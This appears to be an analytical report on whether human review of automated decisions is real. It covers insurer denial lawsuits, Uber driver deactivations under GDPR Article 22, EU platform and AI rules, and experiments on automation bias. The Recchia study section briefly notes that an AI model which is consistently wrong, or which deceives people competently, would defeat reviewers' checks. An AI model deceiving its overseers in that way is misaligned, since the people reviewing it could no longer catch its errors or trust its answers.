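The plaintiffs take the 0.2% appeal rate from *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2021* (Pollitz, Lo and colleagues, 2023), which covers plans that people buy for themselves on the federal website HealthCare.gov. Members of those plans appealed 90,599 of 48.3 million denials, or 0.19%, and the insurers upheld 59% of the denials they reconsidered. The lawsuit thus combines a high success rate for Medicare Advantage appeals with a low appeal rate from a different kind of insurance, where most appeals failed.

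*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), provides better figures. In June 2024, 19 insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed ones. The reversal rate was 97% for appealed denials that naviHealth had issued. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

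These findings support the allegation that appeals usually succeed, but the appeal rate is about 90 times what the plaintiffs suggest. The findings also cover refused admissions, whereas many plaintiffs lost coverage partway through a stay. A denial from naviHealth does not prove that nH Predict influenced the decision.

The table applies each set of rates to 100,000 denials. Cigna's success rate on PxDx appeals is not public, so the last row uses an assumed rate of 100%.

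| Rates used | Appealed | Reversed | Left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged in the UnitedHealth lawsuit (0.2% appeal, 90% succeed) | 200 | 180 | 99,820 |
| HealthCare.gov plans, 2021 (0.19% appeal, 41% succeed) | about 190 | about 80 | about 99,920 |
| Nursing facility admissions, June 2024 (18% appeal, 95% succeed) | 18,000 | 17,100 | 82,900 |
| Cigna's forecast for PxDx (5% appeal, all assumed to succeed) | 5,000 | 5,000 | 95,000 |

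At the alleged rates, patients appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180 of those appeals, so a perfect appeals process would correct only 20 more. Nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. If one in ten was, 9,980 patients would have wrongly lost coverage without appealing, about 55 for every patient who won.

Applying the 90% to everyone would probably overstate the problem, because people have more reason to appeal if their case is strong or their doctor will write a letter for them. But the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal, and some people do not know they can. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, cites a 2023 survey in which only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

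Insurers may also reverse decisions that they still think were right. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's quality rating. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that insurers may prefer to reverse the denial before that happens. This could explain some of the 95% reversal rate, but insurers reversed only 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals. Those stays are more expensive, averaging $24,000 and $43,000 in traditional Medicare, compared with $16,000 in a skilled nursing facility, so insurers have more reason to uphold those denials.

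The inspector general's investigators could not tell from the data how many denials were improper, according to HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care*. Independent doctors could estimate the number by reviewing a random sample of them, as with Anthropic's bans.

### When a reversal comes too late

A successful PxDx appeal can undo most of the damage, because the patient has had the test and gets the money back, though the delay still matters to someone who had to borrow to pay the bill. In post-acute care, the patient needs the treatment while the appeal is under way. If she can't pay for it herself, she has to go without and risk losing progress that a later payment will not restore.

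Patients who appealed a refused nursing facility admission waited around six days for a decision, and 17% waited ten days or more, according to the Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care*. Many stay in hospital while they wait, at greater risk of infections and falls.

Even a one-day appeal can be too slow. Darlene Buckner, one of the plaintiffs, had open-heart surgery in November 2023. UnitedHealth refused to cover rehabilitation or nursing care, so she went home when the hospital discharged her on 16 November. She won her appeal the next day, but because she had already left hospital, she needed a new referral and did not enter a nursing facility until 21 November. Eight days later she was back in hospital. The plaintiffs blame the delay for her complications, though UnitedHealth may dispute this.

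A patient can also win an appeal against one denial and immediately face another. In September 2023, UnitedHealth stopped covering Glennette Kell's nursing care when she could not walk after emergency leg surgery. An independent reviewer restored her coverage on 27 September, but the company had sent a second denial the day before. She later lost an appeal to the same reviewing organisation and paid about $10,000 to stay in care. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth deliberately issues new denials after successful appeals. A new denial can be legitimate if the patient has recovered, but that explanation is harder to accept when the insurer issues it before the first appeal is decided.

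Gene Lokken, the 91-year-old whose estate leads the case, lost his coverage after about 19 days and lost his appeals. His family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. Outside reviewers also upheld denials for two other plaintiffs, Carol Clemens and Frank Perry. These outcomes are hard to reconcile with the claim that over 90% of denials are reversed. The reviewers may have been wrong, or UnitedHealth's decisions may have been easier to defend than the plaintiffs suggest.

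Insurers could keep paying until an appeal is decided. At the $372 a day that Clemens's facility charged, six more days would cost about $2,200. Some patients would appeal only to get extra days of care they didn't need. But insurers can recover from paying for those days more easily than a patient can recover from going home too early.

### The Senate report and the rules on review

In October 2024 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report by its Democratic majority staff on the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. Axios' *Senate report hits Medicare Advantage plans* (2024) reported that internal documents showed UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rising each year as the company introduced automated processes. Politico (2024) reported that Humana's denial rate for one type of care rose 54%, and that CVS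 required prior approval for nearly 58% more requests in 2022 than in 2019.

According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage plans ‘intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits’*, the staff concluded that insurers were using predictive tools to influence decisions, often putting savings ahead of medical need. The rise in denials during automation does not prove that the software caused it, since managers may have tightened the criteria at the same time. The staff's report cites STAT's investigation at least ten times, so it is only partly independent of the evidence in the lawsuit.

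California responded to such concerns with SB 1120, which has been in force since January 2025. Insurers may still use AI to help review claims, but the software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional can make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Signing 50 denials in ten seconds without opening a file would seem to break this rule, even if each letter carries a doctor's name.

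California's SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review, so regulators would need records of which documents a doctor opened and for how long. European courts have faced a similar problem in deciding when a person has genuinely taken part in a decision. SB 1120 also leaves out many patients, because states generally cannot regulate health plans that employers fund themselves. Federal law largely governs Medicare Advantage, so the California law would probably not have helped the patients suing UnitedHealth.

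Federal rules that took effect in 2024 require Medicare Advantage insurers to consider each patient's circumstances and to have a professional with relevant expertise review medical denials. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, said in guidance that year that an algorithm may help predict a patient's length of stay, but an insurer may not end care on that prediction alone. Insurers were still reversing nearly every nursing facility denial that patients appealed in June 2024, when these rules already applied, according to the inspector general's figures.

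The inspector general recommended that CMS fix the problems in the first reviews and regularly collect data on individual requests, including which contractor handled them. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations on nursing facilities. In 2026 it began a pilot programme to collect more detailed data, which it expects to require from 2027. KFF, however, expects the data to take several more years to become available. CMS is also testing AI tools for approving a limited set of services in traditional Medicare, which rarely requires approval in advance.

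### Where the lawsuits stand

The UnitedHealth case has lasted almost three years without a decision on whether nH Predict determined coverage. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim let the breach-of-contract claims continue, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. These claims concern what UnitedHealth promised its members about who would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs could therefore win by showing that the company broke that promise, without proving that the algorithm's estimates were inaccurate.

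In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on whether it designed the algorithm to override doctors' clinical judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. Records of how often staff departed from the estimates, and what happened to those who did, would be especially useful. By August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline, as the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) describes. The plaintiffs are seeking to represent other affected members as a class.

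The case against Cigna has reached a similar stage. Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that on 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked a federal court in California to approve a class of 3 million people. If the courts approve the classes and the plaintiffs win, patients who never appealed could receive compensation years after they paid the bill or went without the care.

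## Uber's deactivated drivers and the legal test of real human review

California's law leaves regulators to work out whether a doctor's signature reflects a real review. Dutch courts faced a similar question about Uber, which has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. Uber closed the accounts of four drivers after its software flagged them for fraud, and told the judges that its staff had checked the flags first. In 2021 a district court accepted that people had made the decisions. In 2023 an appeal court accepted this for only one of the four.

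### From a fraud flag to a closed account

Uber's software, ERAF, uses dozens of rules to look for many kinds of fraud, according to *Uber judgment*, an analysis of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati. Flagged cases went to the operational risk team. Under its protocols, staff were to examine other facts besides the software's information, then confirm or rule out fraud. WageIndicator's *March 2021* reports that Uber said it closed an account only if two team members agreed.

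Uber sent each of the four drivers a message saying that it had deactivated their account for fraud and that the decision was final. Only one message described what the driver had supposedly done. The drivers sued under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, which restricts decisions that software makes alone. They argued that no one at Uber had meaningfully reviewed their cases or asked for their side.

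The Amsterdam District Court ruled for Uber on 11 March 2021. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* explains that the court relied on Uber's own account that a specialised team investigated each flag using its protocols, knowledge and experience. A written procedure is evidence of what staff were supposed to do, but they may have done much less in these four cases.

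Requiring two people to agree helps only if they judge separately. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of mistaken flags. Two reviewers who work independently will both confirm only about 9% of them, but if the second follows the first, the figure stays at 30%.

A month later, in a separate case, the same court annulled Uber's dismissal of other drivers because it was fully automated. The court ordered Uber to restore their accounts within a week and pay €3,536.89 in costs, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Uber had not defended the case and the court ruled by default, so the ruling is weak evidence about how Uber's staff worked.

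### Why the appeal court disagreed

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the four drivers' cases in one of three linked judgments about Uber and a competitor, Ola Cabs. It found that Uber had broken the law in three of the four cases. Turner (2023), a barrister on the drivers' side, quotes the court's finding that the staff reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act".

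Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the three decisions, and the court saw no evidence that the company had contacted these drivers or let them respond. The other driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account, so the court found it plausible enough that a person had really intervened.

The court objected that Uber had failed to show that people made the decisions. It did not decide whether the drivers had committed fraud. Companies that rely on human review therefore need evidence from the individual case, similar to records showing whether an insurer's doctor had opened a patient's file. Figures on how often staff cleared flagged drivers would also help, but they would not prove that anyone had read a particular file.

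An interview with the driver doesn't prove that a human review was real, since the interviewer may have no power to change the outcome. But it can bring in facts that the software lacks. If a rule flags a driver for taking a long detour, the driver may be the only person who knows that the police had closed the usual road. Even a careful, independent reviewer could reach the wrong decision by looking only at the trip data.

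Ji (2026, *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*) argues that research on human oversight focuses too much on the professional using the system, and should also examine whether the person being judged has the chance to understand and question the decision. Three of Uber's drivers had almost no chance to do so, because they did not know what they had to answer.

### The fight over an explanation

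The appeal court also ordered Uber to explain its automated decisions. Uber had refused because the information contained trade secrets and could help people evade its fraud checks. The court held that this did not justify withholding everything. Uber had to disclose which factors it used and roughly how much weight each had, so that drivers could challenge the result.

Six months later the district court found that Uber had still not complied in the cases of two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. It ordered the company to pay €584,000 in accumulated penalties, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* by ADCU, the drivers' union that supported the case. The penalties accrued at €4,000 a day, so the sum covers 146 days of delay, and the court set no upper limit.

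Uber had sent the drivers more information about the staff review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing meaningful about how the software worked. The judge wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business model. The appeal judgment had come more than two years after the first ruling, far too late to prevent even the successful drivers from losing income.

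### The €825 million fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically suspending and removing drivers between 2018 and 2022. The case began with a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from CNIL, the French data protection authority.

The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and when it suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings. Signs of suspected fraud included unnecessary detours and trips that drivers seemed to have accepted without intending to complete. Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You* adds that Uber also failed to tell drivers properly when software made these decisions.

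Uber told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent removals. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had removed only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021 (*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). That number covers one year and leaves out temporary suspensions, so it greatly understates how many people the decision concerns. Uber has appealed and is still contesting two earlier privacy fines of €10 million and €290 million, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

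The fine and the 2023 judgment concern different failures. In the fraud cases before the appeal court, Uber said that people had confirmed permanent removals, but the judges were not convinced that their review was real. The regulator found that nobody had reviewed the temporary suspensions. Uber could therefore have broken the law even if people signed off every permanent removal for fraud.

### What Article 22 of the GDPR requires

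Both disputes depend on Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Uber's account closures clearly had such effects, because they ended the drivers' contracts and cut off their income. As EU Law Analysis (2021) explains, the drivers' first case was mostly about the word "solely".

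If that word is read literally, a company could get around the law by having an employee click "confirm" on every recommendation and claiming that software had decided nothing alone. European data protection regulators closed this gap in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, a reviewer counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision and if they consider all the relevant data. These criteria overlap with the conditions for effective oversight described at the start, but they don't include having enough time for the review.

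Article 22 allows software to decide alone when this is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let people obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A company can therefore comply by having a person make the decision, or in some cases by offering human review afterwards. If the review comes afterwards, a driver may go weeks without pay before the decision is reversed.

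Lawyers have also disagreed about whether people must invoke Article 22 themselves. Metikoš (2023), commenting on the Amsterdam judgments, reads the article as a prohibition, which means the company has to comply even when nobody complains. This matters to drivers who don't know that software removed them. The EU Court of Justice, which has the final word on EU law, also interpreted the article as a prohibition in December 2023.

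### When the score is already the decision

The Court of Justice case concerned Schufa, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from Schufa. Schufa argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

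The judges held that producing the score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. Otherwise neither company might have to explain the result, because Schufa could say it had made no decision about the loan and the bank could say it did not know how Schufa had calculated the score.

Suppose a score of 40 leads a loan officer to refuse nearly every applicant. Even if the officer has formal authority to approve the loan and reads the whole application, the score has still largely determined the outcome. After the ruling, courts have to ask how much a person relied on the automated result, as well as whether a person took part. The judges gave no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong.

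Under the Schufa ruling, classing a decision as automated gives the person affected the protection of Article 22, whether or not the decision was wrong. That protection is useful even when the system is good.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) similarly recommends, though not as a legal interpretation, that organisations treat a system as if it were deciding alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers formally chose between custody and a rehabilitation programme, but in practice they often followed the rating.

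### A case where nobody could review every decision

Drivers are now trying to extend Article 22 from closed accounts to their everyday pay. A foundation called WIE International, which seeks to represent drivers in seven countries, has sued Uber in Amsterdam. In *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of its claim, the foundation claims that software unlawfully decides which trips drivers are offered and what they earn. Consultants working for the foundation estimated that 48% of the Dutch drivers in their data earned less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year.

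The case went to court on 2 September 2026. Uber denies the allegations and says fares depend on the trip, traffic, supply and demand, and that drivers see the offer before accepting it, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Kierowcy Ubera z Polski stawiają zarzuty. Właśnie dołączyli do pozwu przeciwko gigantowi*.

Having a person review every fare is a poor solution. If 100,000 drivers each made ten trips a day, Uber would need about 2,100 reviewers to spend one minute on each fare, and passengers would have to wait for the review. If the drivers win, Uber would more likely have to change its pricing rules, or show that an exception applies and review disputed fares on request.

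### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, sets more specific rules for people who find work through apps. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and provide a contact person who can discuss it. The worker can then request a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

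These rights to an explanation and a review apply to decisions that software has "taken or supported", so unlike the protection in Article 22, they still apply when a person is genuinely involved. Under these rights, the three Uber drivers could have demanded reasons and a reply without first spending years proving that the staff review was symbolic.

Overseers must also have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and platforms may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise punish them for doing their job. Such a rule would be relevant if an employer punished staff for departing from an algorithm's estimate, as the plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealth of doing. An employer could still cite poor performance, so the protection depends on a court or labour inspector being able to uncover the real motive.

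The ban on automatic suspensions could increase losses when someone has taken over a driver's account and is stealing money through it, because the platform may have to wait hours for a reviewer. A platform might instead withhold the suspicious payments and leave the account open, but this could also count as a restriction or a similarly harmful decision. Platforms will need reviewers available at short notice, and national authorities will have to decide how much an automatic safeguard may do before a person reviews the case.

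Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In August, progress across the EU was slow, according to Szabová's *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (2026). The Czech government had published a draft but expected its key provisions to apply only from 1 January 2027. Germany's upper house asked the government for a draft on 25 September, but the government had not published one by 28 September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). CMS's *From gig to guarantee* reported before the deadline that Hungary had not started.

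It is not yet clear which states met the deadline. Workers generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so drivers will depend mainly on the GDPR until their own country passes the necessary law.

### Article 14 of the AI Act, point by point

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets design requirements for human oversight of "high-risk" AI, a category that includes systems for evaluating workers or ending their contracts. Providers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can do the five things listed in Article 14(4). The right-hand column gives invented examples from a fraud review like Uber's.

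| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understanding | Know the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Know that road closures trigger false detour flags, and notice when flags in one city suddenly triple |
| (b) Automation bias | Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output | Treat a flag as a reason to investigate and look for an innocent explanation |
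| (c) Interpretation | Read the output correctly | Know whether a score of 80 means an 80% chance of fraud or only a high rank among drivers |
| (d) Override | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Clear a flagged driver or reopen an account |
| (e) Stop | Intervene in the system or bring it safely to a halt | Halt all new flags after a faulty update |

Overriding a decision corrects a mistake about one driver. But if a software update has wrongly flagged 3,000 drivers, someone needs the power to stop the system before reviewing the cases one by one.

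The point about automation bias is the hardest to enforce. An employer could give reviewers an hour's training and record that they had learned about the danger, even if they went on approving every flag. None of the five points specifies how long a reviewer should have for each case. Providers must enable oversight only "as appropriate and proportionate", so people can dispute what a particular system needs. The AI Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

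A system that closes accounts may still fall outside the AI Act, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. If all of ERAF's dozens of rules were written by people, the Act's Article 14 might not apply to it, but Article 22 of the GDPR covers automated decisions whether or not they involve AI.

Companies also have more time to prepare, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, which were due to start applying that August. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

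### Can a duty to review make matters worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He argued that requiring human review can therefore do harm. It can legitimise a flawed system, because officials and the public assume that somebody will catch its mistakes. It also lets the organisations that buy and build the system shift blame to the person operating it.

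The first Uber ruling supports this concern. Uber described a team of specialists and a rule that two of them must agree, and this was enough for the district court to reject the drivers' claim. But the later appeal is a reason to keep the requirement, because it gave three drivers legal grounds to challenge their removal. Without Article 22, Uber would not have needed to show the court that a person had made the decision.

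Green proposes making organisations justify a system before they use it. A government agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Companies do not normally need public approval for their software, but regulators could require the same evidence from them.

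One way to check whether human review works is to plant known mistakes, as described at the start. For example, a platform could mix 50 flags it knows are false among 1,000 real ones and count how many of the false ones its reviewers clear. If they clear only ten, they have caught 20% of the known mistakes, and the platform should not be allowed to rely on their review to close accounts. Reviewers who cleared every flag would score 100%, so the test would also need to include known cases of fraud.

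The reviewers must not be able to recognise the planted cases, and the platform would need to repeat the test because staff, software and fraud change. The Platform Work Directive already requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated decisions with workers' representatives at least every two years. Regulators could use those evaluations to demand test results, and could suspend any system whose reviewers cannot reliably correct it.

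## Experiments on people who check automated recommendations

Laboratory experiments on human review work much like the test with planted flags. The researchers know which recommendations are wrong, so they can measure how many wrong ones reviewers catch and how many right ones they reverse, neither of which an overturn rate shows.

### Hiring and lending with biased advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment that tested whether professionals would correct a biased system. The team ran it in 2023 for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service.

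First, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants for jobs and loans. As a stand-in for work, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. They also decided how much of a loan to repay when nobody could force them to. The researchers then trained models to predict the results from the applicants' details. A "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while a "fair" model left out gender and nationality. The generic model was right 91% to 92% of the time and the fair one 84.5%. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants.

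In the main experiment, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had no AI advice, about a third saw grades from the fair model, and the rest saw grades from the generic model. The generic model's grades were much higher for men than for women and somewhat higher for Germans than for Italians. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

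The professionals made little use of the advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, and those who received advice earned no more than those who didn't. The professionals were also no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one.

The advice still affected whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians. Overall, they gained little from the system's accuracy but adopted some of its bias.

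Gaudeul and colleagues call the result algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject automated advice, rather than automation bias. They also conclude that participants overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences, but those preferences affected choices about as much with AI as without it.

The setting was artificial. Adding up numbers is unlike most jobs, so professional experience was of little use, and participants stood to gain only a few euros. The warning about discrimination may also have made them more careful than reviewers at work, who might not get one. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, a priority that a warning would not change. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

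### Medical specialists and wrong suggestions

Radiologists were much more willing to follow bad advice in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

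| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column combines the two results for the 40 test images. Since 28 of the 40 suggestions were right, anyone who copied them all would have scored 70%. The two less experienced groups did worse than that, and the very experienced group did about the same. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but it more than doubled the radiologists' chance of noticing when it was wrong. Even so, the most experienced group misread more than half of the images with wrong suggestions.

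These figures do not show how often radiologists make mistakes in hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, notes that the researchers simulated the AI, so the experiment measured how people respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a product in use. A clinic would probably soon stop using a system that was wrong on 30% of images. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how well the radiologists would have done without suggestions.

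A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did make that comparison. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. The groups were so small that one unusually stubborn or trusting reader could change the result, but the pattern matches the mammography study except among very experienced readers.

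In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists rarely changed their minds because of AI, but when they did, they more often introduced an error than corrected one. They judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, first without AI advice and then with it. In 560 assessments with AI, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. They corrected an error in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct judgement in the other 38, or about 7% of all assessments. This 7% is not comparable with the mammography figures, because it is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right.

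### Judging answers in an unfamiliar field

Reviewers often have to judge work they could not do themselves. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recreated this situation with questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language few people know. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants knew that the AI was right most of the time, so they had a reason to believe its answers before checking them.

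In the first of two studies, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions with two options. They answered alone, then questioned a chatbot for as long as they liked and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the chatbot's initial answer was right for three of the four questions each person received. Participants got 55% right on their own and 71% after using the chatbot, compared with 75% for the chatbot's initial answers.

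In 72 of the 192 cases where the chatbot's initial answer was wrong, the participant ended up with the right one. In 20 of those 72, the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that this method would not work on a model that is wrong but consistent, or one that deceives people competently.

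The study used models from 2023, which made more obvious mistakes than current ones. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for reviewers to spot. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment and found that people had probably helped partly because they knew things the model didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

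### Experts doing their own work

People may check AI more carefully when the task is part of their job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks like the ones they do at work. Of the nine that found it, those with experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker evidence. Five of the others used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short online tasks, which encourages them to finish quickly.

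Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the automation bias in the literature comes from participants who had no reason to check properly. This is plausible, but there are few studies, and their breakdown of the nine adds up to ten. Many of the studies that found bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging a present condition. The mammography study is a strong exception because radiologists rate mammograms as part of their job, though no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

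Comparisons between groups doing the same task also suggest that background affects whether people follow wrong AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and participants from West Point, the US military academy, received wrong AI advice on an easy identification task. The West Point group's odds of following it were about 60% lower. The difference may come from training or from how the academy selects its students.

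These findings support using experienced reviewers but also imply that experts may lose their advantage outside their specialty. For example, a heart surgeon reviewing claims for nerve tests may have little more relevant knowledge than an educated layperson.

### When review makes decisions more accurate

Gaube and colleagues reserve the term "synergy" for the most demanding kind of oversight, in which people and AI together do better than either alone. Whether review improves on the system alone depends on three numbers. Let *a* be the probability that the system's decision is right, *H* the probability that reviewers override a wrong decision, and *F* the probability that they override a right one. If there are only two options, overriding a wrong decision always produces the right one, and accuracy after review is:

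a(1 − F) + (1 − a)H

The first part is the right decisions that reviewers leave alone, and the second is the wrong ones they correct. The table shows the effect of reviewers who override 70% of wrong decisions and 10% of right ones, for systems of different accuracy.

| System's accuracy | Wrong decisions corrected per 1,000 | Right decisions spoiled per 1,000 | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
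| 80% | 140 | 80 | 86% |
| 95% | 35 | 95 | 89% |
| 99% | 7 | 99 | 89.8% |

The same reviewers, with the same skill, make the first system more accurate and the other two less accurate, because a more accurate system leaves them fewer errors to correct and more right decisions to wrongly override. Review raises accuracy only when (1 − a)H is greater than aF, which for these reviewers requires a system that is less than 87.5% accurate. Reviewers who still caught 70% of the errors of the 95% accurate system would improve it only if they overrode fewer than 3.7% of its right decisions.

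The formula also explains why Recchia and colleagues' participants did worse than the chatbot. They corrected 72 of 192 wrong answers, so *H* was about 38%. Their final accuracy of 71% implies that *F* was about 18%. They therefore gained about 9 percentage points by correcting wrong answers and lost about 13 by rejecting right ones.

Vaccaro and colleagues' (2024) meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues summarise, similarly found that people and AI together usually did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

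*H* and *F* vary in practice. Reviewers of a very accurate system may catch a smaller share of its errors but also override fewer correct decisions. A company therefore cannot assume that rates measured on one system will hold for a more accurate one.

### Which cases to send to people

Accuracy in the formula means accuracy on the cases people review. In the first example of flagged accounts, only 1.9% of the flags were right, so reviewers had many errors to fix and few right decisions to reverse by mistake. The same classifier was right about more than 99% of all accounts, so having people review every account would have wasted their time.

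A company can use this by sending reviewers only the cases the system is most likely to get wrong. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and the 100 with the lowest confidence scores include 30 of the errors. If the reviewers from the table check only those 100, they correct 21 errors and wrongly change 7 correct decisions, raising accuracy from 95% to 96.4%. If they also check the other 900, they correct 14 more errors but wrongly change another 88 correct decisions, and accuracy falls to 89%.

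Selective review depends on the confidence scores being informative. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends such scores, but warns that automated systems often cannot reliably detect when a case is beyond their abilities. In the example, 20 errors remain among the decisions that nobody reviews, and most of them could affect one group, such as people with unusual jobs or a particular nationality. Regularly checking a random sample of the high-confidence decisions would help reveal this, and people should still be able to appeal those decisions.

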